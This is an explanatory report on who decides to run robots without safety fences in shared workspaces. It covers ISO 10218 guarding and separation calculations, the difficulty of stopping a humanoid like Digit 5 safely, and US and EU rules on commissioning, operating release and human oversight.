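# Human authority over releasing robots from safety cages into shared workspaces

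## What does it mean to release a robot from its cage?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools under automatic control. Factories have long kept them behind fences because an arm strong enough to lift a car door can kill a person, and most robots have had no way to detect people. Releasing a robot from its cage means letting it move under power where people may be. Several firms are now building robots, some with legs, that they intend to run without fences, so who should make the decision to release a robot and what they need to know first have become practical questions.

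### The cage and the shared workspace

A cage, or fenced cell, surrounds everything the robot can reach with fixed guards, usually steel mesh or clear plastic panels. People enter through a gate fitted with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Occupational Health & Safety (2018) describes perimeter guarding with interlocked gates as the most common technique for keeping workers away from robot hazards. According to the magazine, the switch can interrupt the robot's program, the control circuit or the power to the motors, but accepted practice is to cut the motor power so that the stop does not depend on software. The cage protects people even if they know nothing about the robot and cannot predict its next move.

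Cages take up floor space and interrupt work. Even compact cells keep 20 inches of clearance around the robot's workspace, according to ISHN's *Machine safeguarding for robotics*. Any job that needs human hands requires stopping the robot, entering the cage and restarting the robot afterward. Mark Gagas, a vice president at Sensory Robotics, says in Material Handling Wholesaler's *Bridging the Gap* that barriers keep people safe but slow the work down. His firm sells sensors that replace fences, so he has a commercial interest in making that argument.

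A shared workspace is an area that people may enter while the robot is powered and able to move. There is no gate to detect when someone enters, so the equipment must either detect people another way, such as with a laser scanner that sweeps the floor or a light curtain (a row of beams that a body breaks), or limit how hard the robot can press. Engineers calculate the stopping distances and permissible forces for each case.

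In the standards, a "robot cell" need not have a fence. A robot maker explains in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* that an application becomes a cell once it has safeguards that protect people, such as scanners or light curtains. A robot can therefore still be in a cell after it is released from its cage.

### Why the standards dropped the "collaborative robot"

For years manufacturers sold "collaborative robots", or cobots, as arms that could work next to people. The committee behind the main international standard has abandoned the term. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) states in ISO 10218-2 that only an application can be "developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". The standard's definition of an application includes the robot with its gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery.

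The danger depends on more than the arm itself. ISO's drafters contrast a hot metal bolt, a small load that can hurt someone, with a box of paper tissues, a large load that cannot. Jasmeet Singh of the consultancy Infosys told Manufacturing Dive that he would not count a robot holding a sharp tool as collaborative without safeguards around it. Rosanne Jessop, who runs the Australian and New Zealand business of the automation firm Pilz, notes in PKN Packaging News' *What's in a name* that a factory can put the same robot in a fenced cell or in an open space.

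A firm that gives a robot arm a new gripper, load or place on the floor has changed the application and has to assess the risk again, so the choice of robot alone cannot settle whether it can safely work outside a cage.

### Commissioning release, operating release and restart

People who argue about whether "a human should approve" a robot's release often have different decisions in mind.

Commissioning release is the decision to put a robot application into service without a fence. Gagas describes a car manufacturer that had several robots, mobile carriers and human workers on one production line. It installed his company's 3D sensing system, which slows or stops the robots as people approach, so workers could inspect components during production without a fence. By the vendor's own figures, the change cut downtime by 25% and raised productivity by 15%. Before the first shift on that line,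 somebody had to judge whether the sensing would stop the robots in time. Such decisions are rare, allow time for tests, and affect everyone who later works on the line.

Operating release happens during normal work, when somebody sends a robot from a fenced area to a shared one. Suppose a warehouse keeps a humanoid behind barriers while it stacks pallets, and a shift supervisor then sends it down an aisle where people are picking orders. Engineers may have approved the aisle months ago, but the supervisor has to judge current conditions, including who is in the aisle, what the robot is carrying, and whether a spill or a parked trolley has changed the route. If the job recurs, the supervisor may have to make this decision dozens of times a day, with a few seconds for each.

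Restart is the decision to let motion resume after a stop, or after a person has been inside the cell. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, a collection of accident cases, includes one employer's account of the restart procedure at its plant. After the gate had been opened, a worker had to close it and press several buttons before anything could move. The employer reasoned that anyone still inside would notice the gate closing and a colleague at the control panel. Oddly, this relies on the person in danger to notice what is happening, even though the colleague at the panel makes the decision.

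ISO 10218-2 covers commissioning in one clause, transitions in collaborative applications in another, and restart interlocks and resets in an annex. Any argument about human authority should also keep these release decisions separate. An engineer with a month of test results and a supervisor with a radio in one hand are both "a human in the loop", but evidence about how well one decides may be little help in judging the other.

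### The people involved

The manufacturer makes the robot, which is classed in the ISO standards as only "partly completed machinery". The integrator, a specialist firm or a department of the factory, builds the robot into a working application and assesses its risks. The employer, called the "user" in ISO's terms, runs the application. Under the standard, one organisation can hold several of these roles. A safety engineer, who may work for any of the three, checks that the safeguards perform as assumed in the risk assessment.

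The operator is the worker who runs the robot or works beside it. ISO uses the word more broadly, for all working adults whom the employer allows into the area. This includes people with no part in the robot's task, such as a cleaner, a forklift driver or an electrician on the way to another machine. These bystanders share the risk, but they usually have no say in the release and sometimes do not know it has happened. The standard does not cover sites where the general public has access.

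### Digit behind plexiglass

Digit, the best-known humanoid working in a factory, shows why manufacturers want to remove the fence. The two-legged robot, made by the Oregon company Agility Robotics, carries baskets of freshly made parts at a South Carolina plant owned by Schaeffler, a German maker of automotive components. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Digit moves each 25-pound basket from a stamping press to a conveyor belt in about a minute and works two four-hour shifts with a break to recharge. The worker who used to do the job has moved up to a supervisory post. Agility's own engineers map the site and configure the tasks, so the robot's manufacturer does part of an integrator's job.

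The Digit at Schaeffler works behind a plexiglass barrier because it has no equipment for detecting people nearby. The barrier is tolerable for one robot on a fixed route, but enclosing a whole fleet would defeat the purpose of robots sold on their ability to fit into aisles built for people. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argued in a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal as *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that no one can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet.

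Agility also has strong financial reasons to want the barriers gone soon, though these don't make its engineering worse. According to the same report, the company had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 against an operating loss of $140 million, claims some $300 million in multiyear orders, and is going public at a valuation of $2.5 billion. A customer that has signed for a fleet has its own reasons to want the barriers removed.

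### Digit 5: what Agility has announced

On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers and describes as "cooperatively safe". Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, had explained the term at a trade show covered by Tech Briefs (2025). She said cooperative safety means a person and a robot can be in the same place but do not touch the same things, whereas collaborative safety would let them handle one object together. There were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids at that time, she said. The label fits poorly with the ISO committee's decision because it again treats safety as a property of the robot. Digit 5 takes interchangeable hands, including a claw and a five-fingered gripper, and by the committee's reasoning each hand could make a different application.

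Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that the robot's response depends on the kind of human presence it detects. He says it moves aside or stands still to let a person pass when they are some way off, and can fold its legs and sit down when they are very close. Lights and sounds announce its next movement. The Australian technology site techAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers the protective responses if somebody gets too close. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, Agility has also teamed up with FORT Robotics, a safety-controls firm, to add a pendant with which a person can stop the robot at once and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors.

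Almost all of this is the company's account of its own product. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*, describes the robot dropping to its knees as a person turns a corner, so the behaviour exists in at least some form. But one scene cannot show how often the robot would fail to detect a person in poor light or half hidden behind a pallet. Velagapudi declined to say exactly which sensors the robot carries, and described the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough) as something Agility is still building.

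Agility has also pushed back its timetable. In March 2026 it said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year. It now expects to give customers early access in the first half of 2027, with general availability by the end of that year. ISO 25785-1, a dedicated standard for robots that must balance actively, may arrive later still. A mid-2026 article by John Keilman of the *Wall Street Journal*, carried by Mint, gives mid-2028 as the expected date. If both schedules hold, the first customers will have to decide whether to release the robot from its cage about a year before the standard exists.

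That summer, Agility's German rival Neura Robotics told Keilman that its 176-pound biped would try to recover its balance after a fault and, failing that, collapse onto itself instead of toppling outwards. Another rival, the Californian start-up Dexmate, has replaced legs with a heavy wheeled base. Humanoid makers also said they knew of no serious injury or death caused by one of their machines, although videos had circulated of one dancing out of control in a restaurant and another kicking a small child at a show in China. This clean record is little evidence of how safe humanoids would be without barriers, since a McKinsey consultant had put the number in factories at around 200, and Wise's remark suggests that those doing industrial work were in closed-off areas.

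### What is uncertain about the robot's autonomy

A conventional industrial robot follows a stored path. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sensors monitor the position and speed of each axis, and the controller compares the readings with values that somebody taught the robot beforehand. The robot repeats the same motion every cycle, which makes it predictable but not safe, because the arm will follow its path even if a person is standing in the way. But because the path is known in advance, an engineer can draw it on the floor and put a fence around it.

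A learned controller, by contrast, is a neural network that engineers train on many examples, often in simulation, until it turns sensor readings into suitable movements. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes one such controller, a general model that coordinates Digit's whole body, which Agility developed with NVIDIA's simulation tools. Keilman contrasts "deterministic" industrial robots with "probabilistic" humanoids. This shorthand is useful but slightly inaccurate, because a trained network can return exactly the same output for the same input. On an open floor, however, the input never quite repeats. Someone may leave a ladder in the aisle, or a worker may crouch to tie a shoe. Nobody wrote a rule for that scene, and the training examples may not have included one like it. The robot may well respond correctly, but no one can determine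 its response in advance by reading the program.

How far this applies depends on which parts of the robot are learned. At Schaeffler, engineers specify the pickup point, the drop-off point and the type of object, so the uncertainty is mostly in how the robot carries out the task. Digit 5 adds another source of uncertainty because it uses AI algorithms to detect people. A separate safety controller can override a bad movement, but it cannot respond to a person the sensors have not detected.

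Errors are more dangerous when a robot has legs. If a humanoid loses power, "it can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told Keilman. Digit 5 is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, about twice the 143 pounds (65 kg) given for the Digit at Schaeffler. If its centre of mass is at about half its height, a fall to the floor releases about 1,000 joules, as much as one of Schaeffler's baskets dropped from nine metres.

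Cutting the motor power, as an interlocked cage gate does when it opens, is the accepted way to stop an arm bolted to the floor, but it is the wrong way to stop a biped in the middle of a step, because the robot could fall. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an emergency stop for an earlier Digit that keeps the joints powered until the robot can come to rest without falling. If Digit 5 works the same way, a supervisor who presses the button on the pendant starts a controlled manoeuvre that depends on a charged battery, working joints and software that can still track the robot's orientation.

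## Which protections must work without a human decision?

When a shift supervisor sends a robot down an aisle, her permission holds as long as conditions there stay much the same, but protecting the people in the aisle is a separate job. If a picker steps out from behind a rack, an automatic system has to detect the picker and slow or stop the robot within a few tenths of a second, as reliably at the end of the shift as at the start.

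Machinery standards already rely on equipment, not human decisions, for primary protection. Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that the emergency-stop standard treats the stop button only as a supplement to automatic protection. A person may press the button when the automatic protection misses a hazard, but an integrator cannot use it as the main reason for calling an application safe.

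### Four ways to share space

ISO's 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices*, describes four ways for people and robots to share space. ISO 10218-2 now contains most of its content. It covers three of these methods (hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting) in the clause on collaborative applications, and the fourth, monitored standstill, among the general safety functions.

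With monitored standstill, the robot works at full speed until a scanner or light curtain detects someone entering its space. It then brakes, but its motors stay powered while a safety circuit checks that no joint moves. If one does, the circuit cuts the power. This protects people only from the robot's movement, and only where the sensors reach, so a gripper can still drop what it holds. Someone who has walked through a light curtain may also be standing where no sensor can detect them. *Robot safety*, a handbook from the machine-guard maker Axelent, advises extra measures wherever that is possible.

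In hand guiding, the operator moves the robot by pushing a handle. Sensors measure the push, and the controller turns it into motion. Factories often use this to teach a robot new positions, according to Axelent. Hand guiding prevents unexpected moves, but the handle's sensors can't detect the operator's other hand, which may be between the tool and the fixture, or a colleague leaning in from the far side.

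Speed and separation monitoring keeps people and a moving robot apart. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studies cells in which a laser scanner monitors two areas of floor. The robot runs at full speed while the outer "warning field" is empty, slows steadily as a person crosses it, and stops when the person reaches the inner "protective field". Slowing early helps because a slow arm needs less time to stop. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that arms sold as collaborative cost 50% to over 100% more than conventional ones, so a firm may prefer to keep its ordinary robot and add sensors. But a part that slips from the gripper keeps flying after the arm has stopped, and a scanner that sweeps the floor at ankle height cannot detect a hand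 reaching across a table.

Power and force limiting allows contact but is designed to make it harmless. The integrator caps the robot's speed to keep the initial impact within a limit, and the robot stops when its sensors detect resistance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, list further measures from the standard, including rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings. They expect separation monitoring or ordinary fencing to remain the better choice for fast work.

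### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Which protections must work without a human decision depends partly on whether the person can move away. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions distinguishes quasi-static contact, such as a robot clamping a hand in place, from transient contact, such as a robot pushing an upper arm aside. A table in ISO 10218-2 gives force and pressure limits for both types of contact across 29 regions of the body. The table is formally "informative", meaning advisory, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the binding text refers to it and that integrators must now measure contact forces and pressures.

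Axelent's body map, based on the 2016 specification, gives the limits as energy: 2.5 joules for the back, 1.6 for the chest, 0.49 for a hand and 0.11 for the face. An arm that strikes like a 5 kg weight reaches the face limit at about 0.2 m/s, well below walking pace. Axelent advises keeping grippers away from head height.

These force limits assume a fairly blunt robot. Axelent warns that a tool may be pointed, sharp-edged or hot, or may spray something poisonous, and capping the arm's force does not remove those hazards. Stopping the robot may not help a person whose limb is trapped, because the robot arm can stay clamped where it stopped. Someone then needs another way to move the robot arm, and ISO 10218-2 has a clause on movement without drive power.

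Falling objects are outside the calculation too. A 1 kg part that drops one metre onto a foot lands with nearly 10 joules, however gently the arm holding it was moving. A falling Digit 5 would release roughly 1,000 joules, almost 400 times the highest figure on Axelent's map, which is 2.6 joules for the pelvis. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but the difference is far too large for padding to make up.

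### The separation formula

For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator has to work out how close a person may come before the robot must begin to stop. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula, and according to Hartmann and colleagues it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sp is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before contact.
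- Sh is how far the person travels before the robot is at rest: the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the system's reaction time and the robot's stopping time.
- Sr is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake: its speed multiplied by the reaction time.
- Ss is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
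- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The sensors and controller react in 0.1 s, and the arm then needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. The three allowances (C, Zd and Zr) add up to 0.2 m. If a supervisor replaces the automatic detection, she needs a further 1.0 s to notice the person, decide and press stop.

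| Part of the distance | Automatic detection | Supervisor presses stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel (Sh) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 m |
| Robot's travel before braking (Sr) | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 1.1 = 1.10 m |
| Braking distance (Ss) | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances (C + Zd + Zr) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total (Sp) | 1.09 m | 3.69 m |

The required distance grows from about 1.1 m to about 3.7 m because the person and robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s while the supervisor reacts. This assumes a one-second reaction time, and a supervisor who is also answering a radio would probably take longer. Slowing the robot has a limited effect because the person does most of the moving. At 0.25 m/s, the ceiling for "reduced speed" in ISO 10218-2, a supervisor with the same reaction time would still need about 2.4 m if the arm brakes equally hard.

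The result also depends on how fast the integrator assumes people walk. Ding and colleagues give the values in ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards: 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s, on the grounds that its workspace is small. In the worked example, that would shorten the distance by 0.32 m. The assumption may be fair at a small bench, but somebody has to justify it before commissioning release, because the sensors will apply it automatically afterwards.

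### Performance levels

A correct separation distance is no use if the scanner, controller or brakes fail. Engineers therefore grade each safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e, with e the best. heise online reports that the safety controller in an earlier version of the Digit robot has functions at level d, which means the probability of a dangerous failure is at least 10⁻⁷ and below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

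At the upper end of the band, one robot would run continuously for about 114 years between dangerous failures, on average. If a fleet of 150 robots each ran 2,000 hours a year, the operator could expect up to 0.3 such failures a year in each level-d function, or about one every three years. A failure harms someone only if they need the function before a self-test or a technician finds the fault.

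According to Ding and colleagues, engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from how much redundancy the design has, how long each channel lasts before a dangerous fault, what share of such faults the system detects by itself, and how well the channels resist a shared cause of failure. They cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which detection contributes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, which meets the requirement for level e.

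The 2011 standard generally required level d for every safety function. According to the sensor maker SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the 2025 edition sets the level for each function according to risk. Axelent explains that small, slow, weak robots (class I) need only level b for the safety functions in their control system, while the rest (class II) need level d.

### Why a camera with a neural network is hard to rate

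Performance levels suit parts that wear out or break. A neural network can miss a person even when the camera hardware works perfectly, because the person is crouching or wears a colour that matches the floor. The network is likely to repeat the miss whenever the scene recurs. A second camera running the same network may well miss the same person, so doubling the hardware adds much less protection than it would with a relay. An engineer can look up the failure rate of a switch, but there is no equivalent figure for how often a network misses a crouching picker.

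*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the distances in the separation formula must account for hardware faults and for the software's worst-case running time rather than the average.

*Monitoring RAS operation*, University of York guidance by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes such a system. They mounted a camera above a robot cell and trained a network on 24,021 real and simulated images to draw boxes around the robot and the operator. The system discards any detection below a confidence threshold, such as 80%. Wang and colleagues accept that it may therefore miss someone in a single image, and rely on the next images to correct this. At the 30 images a second they recorded, ten misses in a row would last a third of a second. In that time, the 1.1 m gap in the worked example would shrink by nearly 0.9 m.

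Wang and colleagues' warning rule has a similar weakness. It flags a potential risk when the two boxes overlap in the image. For the arm in the worked example, that warning would come roughly a metre too late, although they describe the rule as conservative. They say the approach is "not yet certified for industrial use" and should not be a cobot's only safety system.

Constantin Scholz, a roboticist at the Belgian research institute imec, recommends sensors that update at least 90 times a second and favours deterministic algorithms over ones that rely solely on large annotated datasets. He leads a venture that develops this kind of safety sensing, so he has a stake in this advice, but it fits how performance levels work. Ding and colleagues were equally cautious about a simpler device, the laser scanner that stops their humanoid before obstacles. They left it out of their safety calculation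 because nobody had established its failure rate or its independence from the rest of the robot.

### Zones that adapt

Learned perception can still improve protection, even when it doesn't provide the protection itself. Bajrami and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, put a depth camera in two working factory cells and recorded where people walked over several shifts. Their software replayed those movements against a set of possible protective fields and counted the stops each would have caused. A large field lets the robot run fast but stops it whenever someone passes by, while a small field causes fewer stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. The software proposed the field that lost the least production time, and a safety engineer reviewed the proposal before anyone changed the cell.

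In one cell the safety distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The evidence is thin because confidentiality agreements kept much of the data private and the paper describes no comparison cell. Still, the division of labour between the camera and the laser scanner is sound. Each candidate field had to satisfy the separation requirement for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, even where people seldom went. If the camera misjudged the traffic, the field would be less productive, but the scanner would still stop the robot. No further customers joined the trial, partly because firms did not want to reopen a risk assessment that had already passed.

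Other designs change the stop zone while the robot moves. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the zone is a set of spheres centred on the robot's links. The system recalculates their size every 0.1 s, so they grow and shrink with the arm's speed. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions, and the method added less time than a conventional one that varies speed with distance.

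*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the rule into the motion controller. The controller predicts the smallest gap between robot and person that would occur if the robot began to stop now, and limits the robot's motion accordingly. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop and relies on the allowance C to cover any error. A tight zone of either kind leaves little margin, so late detection puts a person in more danger than it would with a crude, oversized field.

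### How do you stop a robot that needs power to stand?

All four methods end in a stop. The last resort for an arm is an immediate power cut, called a category 0 stop, but this would make a walking biped fall. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between legged robots and safety standards that assume a machine without power is harmless.

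To find where certification fails, researchers surrounded a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, with certified safety equipment in a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent stop commands over a wireless link. The researchers could use existing methods to rate everything up to that command. But the humanoid relies on its balancing software to carry out the command, where the Siemens reference design uses a pair of power switches, and that software has no established failure rate.

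The software also takes time to stop the robot. The robot itself took 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time of the whole chain at about 1.1 s. A person at walking speed covers 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace, and the robot may be moving towards them. The 1.1 s total appears to assume the normal wireless delay of up to 39 ms. If the delay reached the permitted maximum of 192 ms, the response would take nearly 1.3 s.

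The stopping time depends partly on where the robot is in its stride. It can slow quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can itself cause a fall. In a controlled stop, the robot therefore places its foot where it can catch the robot's weight, then settles into a stable stance. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their version to category 1. Category 2 seems closer if the robot then has to keep its motors on to stay upright. They cut the wireless link 12 times, in four different ways, and the robot came to a balanced standstill each time, within 0.5 to 1.3 s. That is encouraging, but 12 successes provide almost no evidence that failures are as rare as level d requires.

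A humanoid robot may already be unable to stop safely when the stop command arrives. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated emergency stops from many moments of a task and trained a network to predict which would succeed. They ran further simulations mainly on states where the network's predictions were poor. While the robot works, the network estimates the chance of a safe stop, and if the estimate drops below a threshold, the robot starts stopping automatically. A supervisor could not judge by eye whether a stop would be safe, because that depends on joint speeds and foot contact that change many times a second.

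In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to carry out the stop as well. In simulation, it brought a G1 safely to rest in 96.4% of 179,650 cases. It succeeded in more than 94% of cases at speeds below 2 m/s and reached the limit of recovery at around 2 to 3 m/s. The starting poses came from recordings of human movement and were probably harsher than factory walking. Even so, a robot that made one emergency stop per eight-hour shift and fell in 3.6% of them would fall 0.0045 times an hour, about 4,500 times the ceiling for level d.

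The robot switches to a controlled fall, in which its joints resist the motion as it goes down, unless two learned estimates both indicate that it can stop upright. Long and colleagues report that this check wrongly allows an upright stop in 3.89% of the cases where one would fail, and that 99.78% of the stops it allows succeed. If both figures describe the same 179,650 cases, the check would also make the robot fall in about a third of the cases where it could have stayed upright.

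A controlled fall may be a reasonable trade-off on an empty floor, where the main risk is damage to the robot, but it is a hazard next to a person. The separation formula has no term for a robot that topples after it has stopped walking, and a machine 1.8 m tall can land on someone nearly that far from its feet. An integrator who cannot rule out a fall would have to add roughly that distance to the separation, or use a barrier to keep people out of the area where the robot could land.

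## Who has the authority to release a robot today?

In the United States, the European Union and Japan, companies decide whether a robot may work without a fence, and inspectors may step in later. An integrator usually needs no permission from a public authority to decide whether to put a barrier around the area where a humanoid could fall. From January 2027, EU law will require an outside assessment of some safety systems based on machine learning before their first use.

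The rules say most about commissioning release and much less about operating release.

| Form of release | Who decides | Evidence the rules call for | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning release | EU: the legal manufacturer, often the integrator. US and Japan: the employer | A risk assessment and, under ISO 10218-2, validation tests | Public authorities, usually afterwards; in the EU, an outside body beforehand for some learned safety systems |
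| Operating release | A supervisor whom the employer appoints | Site procedures; in the EU, for remote starts, a view of the working area | The employer, and the robot's automatic safety functions |
| Restart | A worker whom the employer authorises | A check that nobody is in danger | In the US, during maintenance, any worker whose lock is still on the machine |

### How ISO 10218 divides the work

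Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot before anyone has given it a task. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 1, sets out how the maker measures the robot's stopping time and distance, and how to test the force a small class I robot can exert. Integrators need the stopping figures for the separation formula. The maker cannot judge whether a particular site needs a fence.

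Under Part 2, the integrator makes that judgement. The integrator assesses the risks of the whole application, including any contact between its moving parts and people, then chooses the safeguards, commissions the application and validates it. ISO lists guards, protective devices, safety function settings and contact force limits among the things to validate. The evidence for releasing the robot at commissioning is therefore a risk assessment backed by tests, and it covers only intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

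The ISO standard is meant for robot makers, integrators, and health and safety bodies. It lists employers and employees separately, as people whom the first group's work can affect. A trade union could take part in drafting the standard. The introduction describes the employer only as responsible for using the application, and does not specify who at the employer's site should agree to a release.

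Following the standard does not guarantee legal compliance either. BSI warns that compliance with it "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations", and describes the standard as one voluntary way to meet European requirements. A firm may use another method if it can defend that choice.

### United States: a voluntary standard and binding duties

American integrators also work from ISO 10218, which the national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts as its Parts 1 and 2. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the trade body that publishes the national standard, added a third part for employers because ISO standards do not address user requirements (A3, 2026).

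Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Part 3 of the standard covers what an employer must do to keep a robot cell safe after installation. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) calls Part 3 "guidance". Both descriptions can be right. A firm that claims to follow the standard has to meet its requirements, but no federal rule makes every employer follow it. The Robot Report dates the complete standard to 29 October 2025, so there is little experience yet of how employers use the new part.

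OSHA imposes binding duties, although it has no regulation specifically for robots. Its general machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires one or more methods of guarding and gives barrier guards and electronic safety devices as examples. An employer may therefore replace a fence with a scanner if the scanner protects people.

The same rule is stricter about the point of operation, the place where the machine works on the material. Guarding there must conform to "any appropriate standards" or, where no specific standard applies, keep every part of the operator's body out of the danger zone during the cycle. Power and force limiting allows contact, so an employer who relies on it will want a standard to cite. R15.06 is the obvious candidate, but OSHA and the courts would decide whether it is enough.

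Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can use a consensus standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and has a feasible way to reduce it. OSHA can therefore use R15.06 against an employer who never chose to follow it. OSHA's technical manual is guidance and creates no new duties for employers.

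None of these rules requires an employer to ask OSHA before taking down a fence. If an inspector later finds an imminent danger and the employer refuses to stop the robot, OSHA has to seek an order from a federal court.

### European Union: the manufacturer signs

In the EU, someone must sign for a commissioning release. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Before a machine's first use, its manufacturer must assess the risks, compile technical documentation and issue a declaration of conformity. The manufacturer issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility", and it must include the signatory's name, function and signature.

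A firm that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer. If a car plant's engineers combine an arm, a gripper and a scanner into a working cell, the plant itself must sign the declaration. The arm's supplier expressly leaves the commissioning release to someone else. It signs a declaration of incorporation, which includes a statement that nobody may put the arm into service until the finished machine has its own declaration.

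An employer who bought a finished cell can take on the same responsibility by changing it. Suppose a factory replaces the mesh around an arm with a laser scanner. Under the regulation, this is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and it creates a hazard or increases a risk that calls for new protective devices and changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes the change must then carry out a new conformity assessment. Removing the mesh and adding nothing does not avoid this duty, because the test depends on the protection the change requires, whether or not the factory installs it.

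The test also depends on what the manufacturer planned. If a humanoid's maker assesses both fenced and unfenced work from the start, a customer could switch between them without making a substantial modification. Much of the customer's decision would then depend on an assessment the maker wrote before seeing the customer's workplace.

### What if the robot's behaviour changes after the signature?

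A learned controller may behave differently after an update. European Union legislators expect manufacturers to assess the risks of software updates they foresee at the outset, and of any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. Where appropriate, the technical documentation for an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data should also describe the system's limitations, development and testing.

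The regulation's requirements for control systems set firmer limits on a machine with "self-evolving behaviour". The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time to keep it safe. An update that teaches a robot to grip a box better could fit within the original declaration, but one that sends it into an area nobody assessed would not.

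Most manufacturers can assess their own machines. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists the categories that need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products. The list includes safety components that use machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, and similar systems built into a machine. These systems are covered only when they perform a safety function.

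This line is fairly easy to draw for an arm. A network that chooses how to pick up a part does not need outside assessment if a conventional scanner and safety controller protect people. A biped's balancing software, however, has to carry out the protective stop, so learned balancing could itself be part of a safety function. Digit 5's AI-based detection of people is another likely candidate, if the robot's safety controller relies on it.

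It is also unclear whether the list covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze. Such a network learned its behaviour but no longer evolves, so a manufacturer could argue that it falls outside the list, while a regulator could reply that the hazard is the same. The question matters because frozen networks are easier to test, which gives manufacturers a reason to prefer them.

The European Commission can add a category of machine to Part A if the category presents a serious inherent risk and either lacks harmonised standards or involves uncertain methods of risk assessment. Humanoids without barriers arguably meet both of the last two conditions. But the Commission must also consider accident data from at least the previous four years, and almost none exists because only around 200 humanoids are in factories.

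Even when a notified body takes part, it assesses a design, a single machine or the manufacturer's quality system. It is not involved in a supervisor's later decision to send the robot down a particular aisle.

### The AI Act's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit legal provision on how people should supervise an AI system. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

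Article 26 in turn requires the organisation using the system, which in a factory is the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

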